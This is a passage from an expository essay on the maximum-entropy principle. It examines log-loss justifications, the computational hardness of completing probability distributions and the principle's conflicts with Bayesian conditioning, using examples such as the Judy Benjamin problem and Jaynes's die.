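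Their theory can also use *regret*, the amount by which an action falls short of the best one available, instead of the loss itself. This changes which policy is safest. In the container case, the forgone prize would count against the cautious mixture.

### Is log loss a reasonable default?

Defenders of maximum entropy can reply that people often form beliefs before they know what those beliefs will be used for. The guesser might learn the two marginals today and see the payoff table only tomorrow. Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, argue that she should then presume log loss. They impose four conditions on a default loss for believing something to a given degree when it turns out to be true.

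- Full belief in a truth costs nothing.
- The loss increases as the degree of belief falls.
- The loss depends only on the degree of belief in that proposition, not on beliefs about others.
- If a person treats two subjects as independent, her loss on a joint truth about both is the sum of her separate losses.

Suppose she treats colour and shape as independent, believes "white" to degree x and "sphere" to degree y, and draws a white sphere. Her belief in "white sphere" is xy, so the last condition requires the loss at xy to equal the loss at x plus the loss at y. Together with the other conditions, this means the loss must be a positive multiple of −log. Shore and Johnson's axioms lead to the logarithm in much the same way, by requiring a product to become a sum.

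The conditions rule out many ordinary losses. Squared loss violates the third condition, because the penalty depends on the beliefs about all the states. The guesser's payoffs violate the second, because once her probability for "white sphere" is high enough to make her choose it, raising it further doesn't change her payoff. Log loss is also unbounded, while she can lose at most 50 units on a draw.

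Landes and Williamson prove a more general result than Grünwald and Dawid's, because they do not assume that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. They show that someone who minimises her worst-case expected log loss will have beliefs that are probabilities, that fit the evidence about physical chances, and that maximise a generalised entropy. Philosophers usually defend these three requirements with separate arguments.

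The proof requires that degrees of belief in mutually exclusive possibilities never add up to more than 1. Without this rule, believing everything completely, contradictions included, would minimise log loss, because full belief in whatever turns out to be true incurs no loss. The rule is presented as a convention about scale, but it excludes this absurd solution before the argument about loss begins.

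Landes and Williamson also use a different entropy from Shannon's. Shannon's entropy covers only beliefs about the four full combinations in the container, while they want every belief to count, including beliefs in propositions such as "it is black" and "it is either a black sphere or a white cylinder". The result depends on the weight given to each way of dividing up the possibilities. If every yes-or-no question counts equally, the completion of the container moves from t = 0.180 to about 0.191, and colour and shape are no longer independent. Avoiding worst-case loss therefore does not by itself lead to Shannon's entropy. Landes and Williamson recover Shannon's completion as a limit of these generalised ones, and they prefer it because they also want the answer not to depend on the language used to describe the problem.

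Williamson has also defended moderate beliefs more informally. He argues that extreme beliefs tend to prompt risky actions, so a person should not hold beliefs more extreme than her evidence requires. This is sensible when a risky action requires near-certainty, as when a surgeon operates only if she is almost sure of the diagnosis. In the container example, though, the risky guess becomes attractive at a probability of only 0.089. A moderate probability such as 0.18 therefore prompts the gamble, and only a more extreme one, close to zero, would prevent it. Whether moderate beliefs lead to cautious actions depends on the threshold for acting.

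The default argument is strongest for someone who must commit to her beliefs without knowing how they will be used, such as a forecaster who publishes probabilities for many unknown readers. Even then, the guarantee covers her log loss, not what readers lose by acting on the forecast. A reader who knows his own payoffs can use the original constraints to calculate the safe action for them.

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, considers whether a worst-case argument for Laplace's equal probabilities should be about practical losses or inaccurate beliefs. He prefers the practical version, because the inaccuracy version conflicts with the view that only evidence should determine what a person believes. But a practical justification makes it harder to ignore the actual payoffs once they are known. If the guesser holds a belief in order to avoid losses, she should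 care more about the 50 units she might lose on "white sphere" than about a penalty in bits that she won't actually incur.

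## How hard is the completion to compute?

The arguments so far assume that the decision maker can compute the completed distribution. For the container, this takes one line of algebra because there are four states and one missing number. But n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ states, which is about a billion for 30 variables, and a doctor's list of symptoms and diseases can easily have more than 30 entries.

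A program must check that the constraints are consistent, find the completion, and compute from it the probabilities that the decision requires.

### Can the constraints all be true?

Roughgarden and Kearns, in *Marginals-to-Models Reducibility*, give an example with three yes-or-no variables. The constraints require each pair to always disagree. Any two of these constraints can hold together, but all three can't, because when two of the variables differ, the third must match one of them.

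Complexity theorists call this first task *probabilistic satisfiability*. Ordinary satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a logical formula true, is the special case in which the formula must have probability 1. Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in *polynomial time*, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is still open.

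The problem stays in NP when probabilities are added. If m given probabilities are consistent, some distribution with at most m + 1 states of nonzero probability reproduces them. The container has two given probabilities, and its distribution at t = 0 uses three states. A short list of states and their probabilities can therefore prove consistency, even when there are 2ⁿ states in total. So probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete too.

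### What Paris and Maung proved

Maung and Paris (1990), in *A note on the infeasibility of some inference processes*, observed that a wide class of methods for uncertain reasoning is infeasible if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. *Objective Bayesian Nets for Integrating Consistent Datasets* (Landes and Williamson, 2022) restates two theorems about maximum entropy from Paris's 1994 book. If P ≠ NP, no deterministic algorithm can approximate the completion in polynomial time. If RP ≠ NP, no randomised algorithm can reliably do so. (RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may sometimes answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes".) Dubois (1996), in *Book reviews*, called the book's complexity results "very pessimistic" but noted that they concern the worst case.

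Computing a single probability in a completion can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula has a solution. Given any formula with n variables, we can add a variable s and n + 2 spare variables, and require with certainty that the formula or s is true (or both), and that if s is true, so are all the spare variables. These constraints are always consistent. The completion gives every permitted state the same probability, because there are no other constraints. There are 2ⁿ permitted states with s true. If k assignments make the formula true, there are k × 2ⁿ⁺² permitted states with s false. The probability of s is therefore 1/(1 + 4k), which is 1 if the formula has no solution and at most 0.2 if it has any, so even a rough estimate of this probability is enough to tell whether a solution exists.

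In this example, the completion is easy to describe, and only the third task, reading off a probability, is hard. Computing the probability exactly requires counting the formula's solutions. Such counting problems form the class #P, and the hardest of them are at least as hard as any problem in NP.

The hardness claims depend on different assumptions.

| Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm checks consistency | P ≠ NP |
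| No polynomial-time algorithm approximates the completion | P ≠ NP |
| No randomised polynomial-time algorithm approximates it | RP ≠ NP |
| Some completions take exponential time | Exponential Time Hypothesis |

The last claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the claim has lost its support. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Paris's theorems don't rely on the hypothesis. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't make completions easy to compute, because deciding whether a formula has a solution is a different problem from counting its solutions.

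### Searching for the multipliers

Lagrange's method gives the completion one multiplier λₖ per constraint, so a program can search for a few multipliers instead of 2ⁿ probabilities. It minimises the *dual* function

D(λ) = ln Z(λ) − Σₖ λₖFₖ.

D is the expected log loss, in natural logarithms, from announcing the distribution with those multipliers, and it is the same under every consistent distribution. D is therefore never less than the greatest entropy, and its minimum equals that entropy. The slope of D with respect to λₖ is the mean of fₖ under the trial distribution minus the required mean Fₖ. The program raises λₖ if the trial mean is too low and lowers it if the mean is too high.

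For Jaynes's die, Newton's method can start at λ = 0, a fair die, whose mean of 3.5 is 1 below the required 4.5. Dividing this shortfall by the variance, 2.92, gives λ = 0.343, where the mean is 4.434. Dividing the remaining shortfall of 0.066 by the new variance, 2.38, adds 0.028 and gives λ = 0.371, which is correct to three decimal places.

The dual problem has few unknowns, but each step of solving it requires computing a gradient from means over all the states. Each mean is a sum of six terms for a die and 2ⁿ terms for n yes-or-no variables. Computing the gradient can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

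### Completing is as hard as counting

Singh and Vishnoi (2013), in *Entropy, Optimization and Counting*, proved that this link with counting works in both directions. In their setting, each state is a subset of m given elements, and the constraints give the probability that each element is included. Their first theorem shows that a program that can sum the states' weights, exactly or approximately, can also find multipliers whose distribution has nearly the greatest entropy and matches every given probability within a chosen error. Their second theorem shows the converse under mild conditions on the set of states. A program that can approximate the greatest entropy for given probabilities can also count the states approximately.

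The converse relies on the fact that entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states, and equals it when all states are equally probable. We can therefore find the number of states by trying different marginals and looking for the highest entropy. In the container, the highest entropy is 2 bits, when both marginals are one half, so there are 2² = 4 states.

How hard the completion is to compute depends heavily on the kind of state. If the states are ways of pairing workers with jobs, exact counting is #P-hard, but good randomised approximations exist, so the completion is feasible. If the states are pairings in a general network, where anyone may be paired with anyone, nobody had an efficient way to approximate the count when Singh and Vishnoi wrote, and their theorems showed that computing the completion is equivalent to approximating that count.

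The search also needs a limit on how large the multipliers can be. Singh and Vishnoi use the *ellipsoid method*, which starts with a region that must contain the best multipliers, uses the slope at the centre to discard half of it, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and repeats. But the multipliers can be enormous, and Singh and Vishnoi's bound on their size is proportional to 1/η, where η is the distance from the given probabilities to the edge of what is possible. The bound therefore becomes useless near the edge.

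Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Maximum Entropy Distributions*, removed this dependence on η. They accept multipliers that bring the dual within ε of its minimum, and show that suitable ones exist with a total length of at most a constant times

m^(3/2) × M × (log N + log(m/ε)),

where N is the number of states and M is the largest whole-number coefficient needed in the inequalities that describe the possible marginals. (This is for a uniform starting distribution.) The bound holds for every possible set of marginals, including those on the edge.

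If a coin lands heads with probability one in a million, the multiplier is about −13.8, while the older bound only guarantees that its size is below about 693,000. If heads has probability zero, the exact multiplier is minus infinity, but a multiplier of −13.8 still brings the dual within a millionth of its minimum.

The new bound is useful only if M stays small. Straszak and Vishnoi also construct sets of states with large M for which no polynomial bound is possible, and their proof relies on no unproved conjecture. Even when the multipliers are small, a program still has to do the counting.

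Their method also limits the effect of measurement error. When M is small and two sets of marginals differ by δ, the completions differ by at most √δ times a factor that grows polynomially with m and log(1/δ). This helps someone who estimates marginals from a sample, but the square root makes the guarantee weak. An error of 0.0001 in the marginals allows a difference of 0.01 in the completions before multiplying by the factor.

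### Fitting a table by turns

*Iterative proportional fitting* is an older method that needs no calculus. It takes one constraint at a time and multiplies the relevant probabilities by whatever factor makes that constraint true. This usually breaks earlier constraints, so the method cycles through all of them again.

For the container, fitting from equal probabilities takes one round. Fitting the colours gives each black combination a probability of 0.35 and each white one 0.15. Fitting the shapes then gives the completion, which is 0.42 and 0.28 for the black combinations and 0.18 and 0.12 for the white ones. A second round leaves these probabilities unchanged.

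Suppose instead that the guesser has seen other containers from the same workshop, in which 80 percent of the objects were black spheres or white cylinders. She starts from those proportions and looks for the consistent distribution with the least relative entropy from them.

| Step | Black sphere | Black cylinder | White sphere | White cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
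| Round 1, colours | 0.560 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.240 |
| Round 1, shapes | 0.542 | 0.147 | 0.058 | 0.253 |
| Round 2, colours | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.244 |
| Round 2, shapes | 0.545 | 0.152 | 0.055 | 0.248 |
| Limit | 0.546 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.246 |

The black entries total 0.5 but should total 0.7, so the first step multiplies both by 1.4. After two rounds, the shape totals match their targets exactly and the black total is 0.697. "White sphere" ends at 0.054, below the crossing point of 0.089, so she now guesses "black sphere". The decision was already clear after the first step, well before the probabilities settled.

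Because every step only multiplies, a program can store one factor per constraint value instead of the whole table. But Goldman and Rivest point out in *Making Maximum Entropy Computations Easier By Adding Extra Constraints* that checking a constraint still requires adding up the probabilities of the relevant states, and there may be exponentially many of them.

### Splitting the problem with a graph

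Large problems become manageable when each constraint involves only a few variables. If one table relates colour to material and another relates material to shape, the completion is

p(colour, material, shape) = p(colour, material) × p(material, shape) / p(material).

The completion of a chain of 30 yes-or-no variables, with a table for each neighbouring pair, can be computed without a search. It needs 29 tables of four numbers instead of about a billion probabilities. Williamson (2002), in *Maximising Entropy Efficiently*, notes that a program can list the completion's independences before maximising entropy and use them to reduce the computation.

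Goldman and Rivest describe a test for whether a direct formula of this kind exists. The test repeatedly deletes any variable that appears in only one table and any table whose variables all appear in another. If nothing is left, the formula exists. With the tables AB, ACD, DE and AEF, deleting the variables B, C and F leaves A, AD, DE and AE. The test then deletes table A, because AD contains it. The remaining three tables form a triangle from which nothing more can be deleted, so the test fails.

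Their remedy is to collect a joint table for A, D and E as well, which makes iteration unnecessary. This works only while the raw data are still available, and the extra table adds information that may change the completion.

A program that has only the original tables must iterate, but it can still save work by summing over the variables in a good order. The six variables have 64 combinations, but if the program sums over C first, then D, then F, it never handles more than three variables at once. The best order is hard to find in large problems, and Goldman and Rivest conjecture that finding it is itself NP-complete.

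Landes and Williamson apply the same idea to datasets that measure different variables. In one of their examples, four variables form a ring, with a dataset for each neighbouring pair. Their algorithm links two opposite variables, which splits the ring into two triangles. No dataset measures those two variables together, so the algorithm must find the missing numbers by optimisation. With yes-or-no variables, it has three numbers to find, compared with seven if it didn't use the graph. In tests with three artificial datasets, the algorithm built models that brute force could not.

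Splitting fails when the constraints connect the variables too closely. If every pair of variables has a table, the problem can't be split at all. A ten-by-ten grid with constraints between neighbours still splits into pieces of 11 variables, with about 2,000 combinations each. On a hundred-by-hundred grid, some piece must have at least 101 variables.

### What working programs do

PIT, the reasoning program associated with Schramm, reduces the number of states before it maximises entropy. *tabl* (Fischer and Schramm, 1996) describes the compiler that does this. In its example, three yes-or-no variables (bird, animal and flying) give eight states, and "Birds are animals" rules out two of them. No constraint distinguishes flying non-animals from non-flying ones, so the compiler merges those two states and counts the merged state twice, which leaves five unknowns.

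On real problems, the compiler handled up to 25 variables and 100 constraints in reasonable time, and PIT could then find the completion within a few seconds. Without merging, 25 variables would give 33 million states, which Fischer and Schramm considered far beyond the computers of 1996. An ordinary laptop can now store a list of that length, but each additional variable doubles the memory needed. The compiler can also merge fewer states when the constraints distinguish between more of them.

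SPIRIT, an expert-system shell from the University of Hagen, accepts rules with probabilities, such as "if A, then B with probability 0.8". Rödder and Xu's *Entropy-Driven Inference and Inconsistency* explains that SPIRIT starts from equal probabilities and applies a generalised form of proportional fitting, which converges if the rules are consistent. It failed to converge even on a small knowledge base for Chinese medicine, with seven variables and 37 rules, because the experts' rules contradicted each other. Rödder and Xu repaired the knowledge base by dividing the rules into seven groups and finding a compromise between them. This changed ten of the rule probabilities, one of them from 0.80 to 0.73.

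Knowledge about many individuals is harder to complete, because the number of states grows exponentially with both the number of individuals and the number of properties. Matthias Thimm, in a paper in Beierle and Kern-Isberner's collection *Evolving Knowledge in Theory and Applications* (2011), avoids part of this growth by treating individuals as interchangeable if the knowledge base contains the same information about them. In his example, 80 percent of birds fly, but Tweety flies with probability only 0.3. Tweety and three other birds have 16 combinations of flying and not flying. Since the other three are interchangeable, the method only has to track whether Tweety flies and how many of the others do, which leaves eight cases. For Tweety and 1,000 others, there would be 2,002 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰¹.

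Thimm proves that the growth is no longer exponential in the number of individuals if every predicate describes one individual at a time. It can still be steep, since there are about 26 billion cases for a hundred interchangeable individuals, each with three yes-or-no properties. The method is still infeasible in general for relations between individuals. More recent work has applied this kind of counting to probabilistic description logics, which are languages for defining concepts and stating facts about individuals.

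### Is it cheaper to keep the whole consistent set?

A decision maker who keeps every consistent distribution can test each action with a linear program, but the full program also has 2ⁿ unknowns. Roughgarden and Kearns show that the dual approach works here too, with an easier subproblem. Testing consistency requires repeatedly finding the single most probable state of a network, whereas finding the completion requires summing over all states. The same reduction works for comparing actions if their utilities depend only on variables that already share a constraint.

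Finding the largest term is sometimes much easier than adding up all the terms. For example, finding the best way to pair workers with jobs takes polynomial time, but counting the possible pairings exactly is #P-hard. Both tasks are easy on chains and trees.

With the linear programs, the decision maker can also stop early. Pittarelli (2013), in *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, considers someone deciding whether to go to the beach, who should stay at home if the probability of rain is above 0.5. She has seven statements about temperature, pressure, humidity and the month. Two of them imply that the probability of rain is between 0.35 and 0.6, which leaves the decision open. Three others imply that it is between 0.55 and 0.95. She can now stay at home without using the last two statements, because further constraints can only remove distributions.

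A completion based on only some of the constraints has no such guarantee. In the drug example, adding the overall recovery rate reversed the decision. Pittarelli concludes that computing a single estimate is "neither necessary nor wise".

In other respects, completion takes less computation. The decision maker computes it once and can then use it to evaluate any number of actions, even if the payoffs change later. Testing for E-admissibility requires solving a separate linear program for each action, and solving them again if the payoffs change. The test may still leave several actions admissible.

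Keeping the whole set of consistent distributions does not avoid the worst case either. Suppose someone offers a bet that wins 1 if the variable s from the satisfiability construction is true and loses 1 if it is false. If the formula has no solution, every consistent distribution makes s certain, and only taking the bet is E-admissible. If the formula has a solution, the probability of s can be anything from 0 to 1, and declining is E-admissible too. If a program could always tell these two cases apart in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

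## Does it agree with learning from evidence?

A computer can easily complete a model with two yes-or-no variables, but even a model that small can respond strangely to information. Suppose a doctor knows that 80 percent of people with a certain disease cough, but doesn't know how common the disease is. Schramm and Greiner complete a model of this form.

| | Cough | No cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
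| Disease | 0.362 | 0.090 | 0.452 |
| No disease | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.548 |

The constraint allows the disease to be very rare or nearly universal. The maximum-entropy completion gives it a probability slightly below one half. A system that must choose between "disease" and "no disease" therefore chooses "no disease", although nobody told it anything about how common the disease is.

### Why a described condition loses probability

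Let x be the probability of the disease, and let h be the entropy of coughing among people who have it, in natural logarithms. No constraint concerns coughing among healthy people, so the completion splits them evenly, which gives them an entropy of ln 2. The entropy of the whole model is

−x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) + xh + (1 − x) ln 2.

Its slope is zero when ln((1 − x)/x) + h − ln 2 = 0, so

x = e^h / (e^h + 2).

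If 80 percent of people with the disease cough, h is 0.500 and e^h is 1.65, so x is 0.452. Since h cannot exceed ln 2, x cannot exceed one half, and it reaches one half only if exactly half of the people with the disease cough. Any higher or lower share makes the disease less probable. If everyone with the disease coughs, h is zero and the disease has probability 1/3.

The effect grows with the amount of description. Suppose a textbook lists five separate symptoms, each present in 80 percent of cases. The completion treats the symptoms as independent among people with the disease, so their entropies add up, and

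x = e^(5h) / (e^(5h) + 2⁵) = 12.2 / 44.2, or about 0.28.

Suppose treating a sick person gains 2 and treating a healthy one loses 1, so treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above one third. With three symptoms in the model, the probability is 0.36 and the doctor treats. If she adds a fourth symptom to the model, without examining the patient or learning anything about how many people are ill, the probability falls to 0.32 and she does not treat.

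Stating the probability of the disease fixes the problem. If the doctor adds that one patient in a hundred has it, the probability stays at 0.01 however many symptoms she describes. This constraint matters even more once she examines someone. For a patient with all five symptoms, the completion gives the disease a probability of 0.10 with the constraint and 0.80 without it.

If she has no such figure, entering 0.5 would be her own assumption. She could describe healthy people instead, but the probability of the disease would then depend on which group's coughing is harder to predict. In the model with one symptom, the probability returns to 0.5 if she adds that 20 percent of healthy people cough, and rises to 0.57 if she adds that 5 percent do.

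Schramm and Greiner use the example to prove that maximum entropy decides more questions than indifference and independence do together. A distribution that gives the disease a probability of 0.8 also satisfies the constraint and both principles. Schramm and Greiner count the additional decisions as an advantage, but no evidence supports the additional decision in this example.

### Judy Benjamin

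Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, turned the same effect into a well-known puzzle. He had been sympathetic to minimising relative entropy as a rule for revising beliefs, partly because it agrees with two accepted rules. *Bayesian conditioning* applies when a person learns that an event happened and replaces each old probability with the probability given that event. *Jeffrey's rule* applies when experience only shifts the probabilities of several exclusive cases, as when someone glimpses a cloth by candlelight and becomes fairly sure that it is green. That person adopts the new probabilities for the cases and keeps the old conditional probabilities within each.

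Van Fraassen then tried a kind of information that neither rule obviously covers. Judy Benjamin, the soldier from the film *Private Benjamin*, is lost during war games. The area is divided into a friendly Blue half and an enemy Red half. Each half has a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and Judy gives a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four. Her patrol describes its movements over the radio. Before the radio fails, the duty officer replies that he doesn't know whether they are in Red territory, but that if they are, the probability is 3/4 that they are in its Headquarters area.

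Minimising relative entropy raises the probability that Judy is in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.533, even though the message seems irrelevant to whether she is there. Because her starting probabilities are equal, the doctor's formula applies again, with Red in place of the disease. If the officer had said 7/8, the probability of Blue would have risen to 0.58, and as his figure approaches 1, it approaches 2/3. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking, and more so as the estimated danger grew.

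Suppose Judy can fire a flare, and that firing it gains 10 if she is in Blue territory and loses 11 if she is in Red. If her probability of being in Blue territory is 0.5, firing has an expected loss of 0.5, so she keeps the flare. If it is 0.533, firing has an expected gain of 0.19, so she fires it.

### Should Blue become more likely?

The best defence of the rise came from P. M. Williams, whose reply van Fraassen added in a footnote. If the officer's figure is exactly 1, Judy learns that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally probable areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue must be 2/3. A rule that left Blue at 0.5 for every figure below 1 would have to jump to 2/3 when the figure reached 1. Van Fraassen conceded that this argument might be the start of the justification he had been looking for.

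Others think Blue should stay at 0.5. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997; online 2013) enlarges the list of states so that Judy can condition on the message itself. Each Blue area then keeps its 1/4, while Red Headquarters gets 3/8 and Red Second Company 1/8. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) calls this "arguably the more intuitive answer". In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all. It gives the same numbers if Judy divides the possibilities into Blue and the two Red areas and keeps Blue at 0.5.

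Swapping the two distributions in relative entropy gives the same result. The usual rule minimises the sum of new × log(new/old), and the inverse rule minimises the sum of old × log(old/new). If x is the new probability of Red, the only part of the inverse sum that depends on x is −½ log x − ½ log(1 − x), which is smallest at x = ½. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad defend the inverse rule on grounds of accuracy in *Learning From Conditionals* (2019). The rule also fits the log-loss game, because the sum it minimises is the extra log loss that Judy expects, judging by her old opinions, from announcing the new ones.

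Eva and colleagues still recommend ordinary conditioning when the message makes something certain, so Williams's jump remains. The probability of Blue is 0.5 if the officer says 99.99 percent and 0.667 if he says 100. Another example suggests that 0.667 may be the wrong answer. In slides by Douven and Romeijn (2009), Sarah learns that if it rains tomorrow, she and her friend cannot have sundowners (drinks at sunset) at the Westcliff. She rules out rain together with sundowners, but doesn't think rain is any less likely than before.

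Conditioning on the remark would make the walker with the umbrella more optimistic about the weather. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. Suppose she also gives sundowners a probability of 0.5 whatever the weather. Conditioning removes "rain and sundowners", which has a probability of 0.3, so the probability of rain falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. She now leaves the umbrella at home. But if the remark was only about the drinks, the probability of rain is still 0.6, and leaving the umbrella is worth less than taking it (4 versus 5).

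Eva and colleagues answer a similar example by saying that the model omits part of the evidence. Harry sees Sue buying a ski outfit, and then hears that her father will take her skiing if she passed her exam. Harry should now think it more likely that she passed, but conditioning on the conditional alone makes it less likely. When they add the ski outfit to the model, and assume that Sue would hardly have bought it if she had failed, the probability that she passed goes up. The added assumption seems to account for most of that increase, but they are right that Harry has learned more than one thing.

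They also separate what a message means from how to update on it, and much of the disagreement about Judy is about what the message means. Suppose each of the four areas has 24 possible landing sites. The officer may have compared the patrol's description with his map and crossed out 16 of the sites in Red Second Company. That leaves 8 there and 24 in Red Headquarters, which gives his 3/4. Blue then has 48 of the 80 remaining sites, a probability of 0.6, and Judy should fire the flare. Or he may just know that three quarters of the patrols that land in Red territory land near Headquarters. Then Blue stays at 0.5 and she should not fire. Maximum-entropy completion gives Blue a probability of 0.533, which is wrong in both cases.

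In *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020), Anubav Vasudevan tries to make sense of the maximum-entropy answer with an approach that resembles Jaynes's counting argument. He considers a long list of landings, treats every sequence of areas as equally likely, and keeps those in which three quarters of the Red landings are near Headquarters. An uneven split has fewer arrangements than an even one, so sequences with fewer Red landings make up a larger share of those that remain. In *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019), McCutcheon reports that Vasudevan sees the method as a form of charity, in which Judy assumes that the officer has left out nothing relevant. McCutcheon offers a rival example that favours the inverse rule. Judy's assumption seems generous, since her radio has just failed and she cannot ask the officer anything more.

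More recent proposals focus on what "if" means. McNamara (2024) argues that standard Bayesian rules suffice, given an account of conditionals inspired by one that van Fraassen published in 1976. On van Fraassen's account, "if Red, then Headquarters" is true if the first Red situation in a sequence of possible situations is a Headquarters one. The conditional is then independent of whether Judy is in Red territory, so raising its probability to 3/4 leaves the probability of Blue at 0.5.

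In *Learning as Hypothesis Testing*, Vandenburgh treats a conditional as evidence about which of several hypotheses is true. His example is a die that always shows 3 when it shows an odd number. Minimising relative entropy gives 2, 3, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each, which no unloaded six-sided die can have. If the maker printed a 3 on every odd face, the probability of an odd result is still 1/2. A bet that wins 2 on an odd number and loses 1 otherwise is then worth 0.5, but its value under the completed model is −0.25, so someone using that model would decline it.

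### Evidence that can only push one way

Whatever uneven split the officer reports, the probability of Blue rises, and Judy could work this out before she calls. This never happens with conditioning, because a person's present probability is then the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each message is. If every possible message would raise her probability of Blue, that probability should already be higher.

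Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found the same conflict for constraints on means in 1971. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (Yu, 2025) sets out their proof using a die. Someone gives each face a probability of 1/6, and will later learn the die's mean. If she responds by maximising entropy, her new probability for face n is proportional to exp(λn), where λ depends on the mean and is zero only when the mean is 3.5. Plotted against n, these probabilities form a flat line if λ is zero and a curve that bends upwards otherwise. Any average that includes one of the upward-bending curves also bends upwards. But conditioning requires her new probabilities, averaged over the means she might learn and weighted by how probable she thinks each mean is, to equal 1/6 for every face. The average can therefore include only the flat line, so she must already have given a mean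 of 3.5 a probability of one.

If she was not so sure, her decisions can cost her money. Suppose she expects to hear that the mean is either 2.5 or 4.5. Today she gives "1 or 6" a probability of 1/3, so she sells a ticket for 0.35 that pays 1 if the next toss shows either number. Jaynes's solution for a mean of 4.5 gives these two faces probabilities of 0.054 and 0.347, or about 0.40 together. By symmetry, the total is the same for a mean of 2.5. Whichever mean she hears, she will then buy the ticket back for 0.39, taking a loss of 0.04 that she could have foreseen when she sold it.

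The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded in 1986 that we should not regard maximum entropy as an extension of Bayesian conditioning, because the two agree about such constraints only in a degenerate model, where people learn from the evidence what they already expected.

### Can the two rules live together?

Jaynes answered in 1978 that a statement about a mean concerns probabilities and does not describe an event. It can serve as a constraint, but one cannot condition on it, so maximum entropy and conditioning apply to different kinds of information. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* makes a similar distinction, with observations entering through the likelihood and information about expected values restricting the prior.

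This is a good answer for someone who has the constraint from the beginning and never acted on equal probabilities. It doesn't help the person with the ticket, who acts on one completion today and another tomorrow. Hunter can't use it either, having argued that maximum entropy is a "dynamic" theory of how beliefs should change, while probability theory supplies the "static" conditions on beliefs held at one time. If maximum entropy is a rule for changing beliefs, its conflict with the standard rule is a serious problem.

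Williamson accepts the conflict and gives up conditioning as a general requirement. On his view, a person should work out her probabilities afresh from all her current evidence instead of updating her earlier ones. Where the two rules disagree, she should follow maximum entropy. She could avoid the losing trade by refusing to sell the ticket, because she can see that her valuation will go up. But then she is no longer willing to trade at the price her completed model gives, and the forced decision was supposed to come from that model.

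Brian Skyrms tried in 1985 to show that there is no real conflict. A mean of 5 is not an event for a single toss, so he proposed considering long sequences of tosses, where "the average is close to 5" is an event. Someone who starts with all sequences equally likely can condition on that event. By the conditional limit theorem, her probabilities for one toss then approach the maximum-entropy completion.

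But Yu mentions another way to enlarge the list of states, which replaces sequences with probability distributions over the six faces and treats them all as equally likely. It also starts by giving each face a probability of 1/6. The distributions with a mean of 5 form a region with five corners, and averaging the corners gives the new probabilities.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
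| Sequences equally likely | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| Distributions equally likely | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.543 |

An even-money bet on a six is worth taking under the second set of probabilities but not under the first. Both sets come from properly conditioning on the same information, so being a good Bayesian does not determine whether to take the bet.

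Yu defends Skyrms. In Skyrms's space, Friedman and Shimony's result is just the law of large numbers, since nearly all long sequences average about 3.5 when every sequence is equally likely. Giving that average a probability of one does not rule out other averages, so a person who learns that the mean is 5 can still revise her opinion. Arthur Hobson made a similar point in 1972, writing that such predictions are "only the best predictions possible" on the given data and may turn out wrong. Yu adds that every way of enlarging the space implies some opinion about what the evidence will be. If that were an objection, it would rule out all of them and leave Bayesians no way to learn from a reported mean.

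This is right about learning, but the person may also have to bet before the evidence arrives. Suppose someone asks her to bet 1,000 units, to win 1, that the long-run average of an unfamiliar die will fall between 3.4 and 3.6. If she treats all long sequences of rolls as equally likely, she should accept, because she is practically sure to win. If she treats all distributions as equally likely, her chance of winning is about 12 percent and she should refuse. Yu doubts that anyone can say why one set of opinions about future evidence is worse than another. But if a set of opinions would lead her to take this bet on a die she knows nothing about, that seems a good reason to consider it worse.

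### Treating a sample average as exact

So far the mean has come from a reliable message. In practice it usually comes from data, and the standard rule sets the expected value equal to the sample average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on the choice of this rule.

The usual rule fails badly with small samples. If someone tosses a die once and gets a six, the sample average is 6. Only one distribution has that mean, so the completion assigns probability 1 to another six, and she would bet everything she owns on it. Laplace's rule of succession follows from conditioning when all distributions over the faces are equally likely beforehand. It adds one to the count of each face before calculating the shares, so it gives another six a probability of 2/7.

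The problem shrinks with more tosses. A commenter on *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* observes that Laplace's rule gives an expected value close to the sample average but not equal to it. For a die that has averaged m over N tosses, the expected value is (21 + Nm)/(N + 6), so an average of 4.5 after 20 tosses gives 4.27. The bet on Jaynes's die wins 2 on a six and loses 1 otherwise. It loses about 0.1 per toss if the model is completed with a mean of 4.27, but looks favourable if 4.5 is treated as exact. After 1,000 tosses with the same average, the expected value is 4.49, which leads to the same decision as 4.5.

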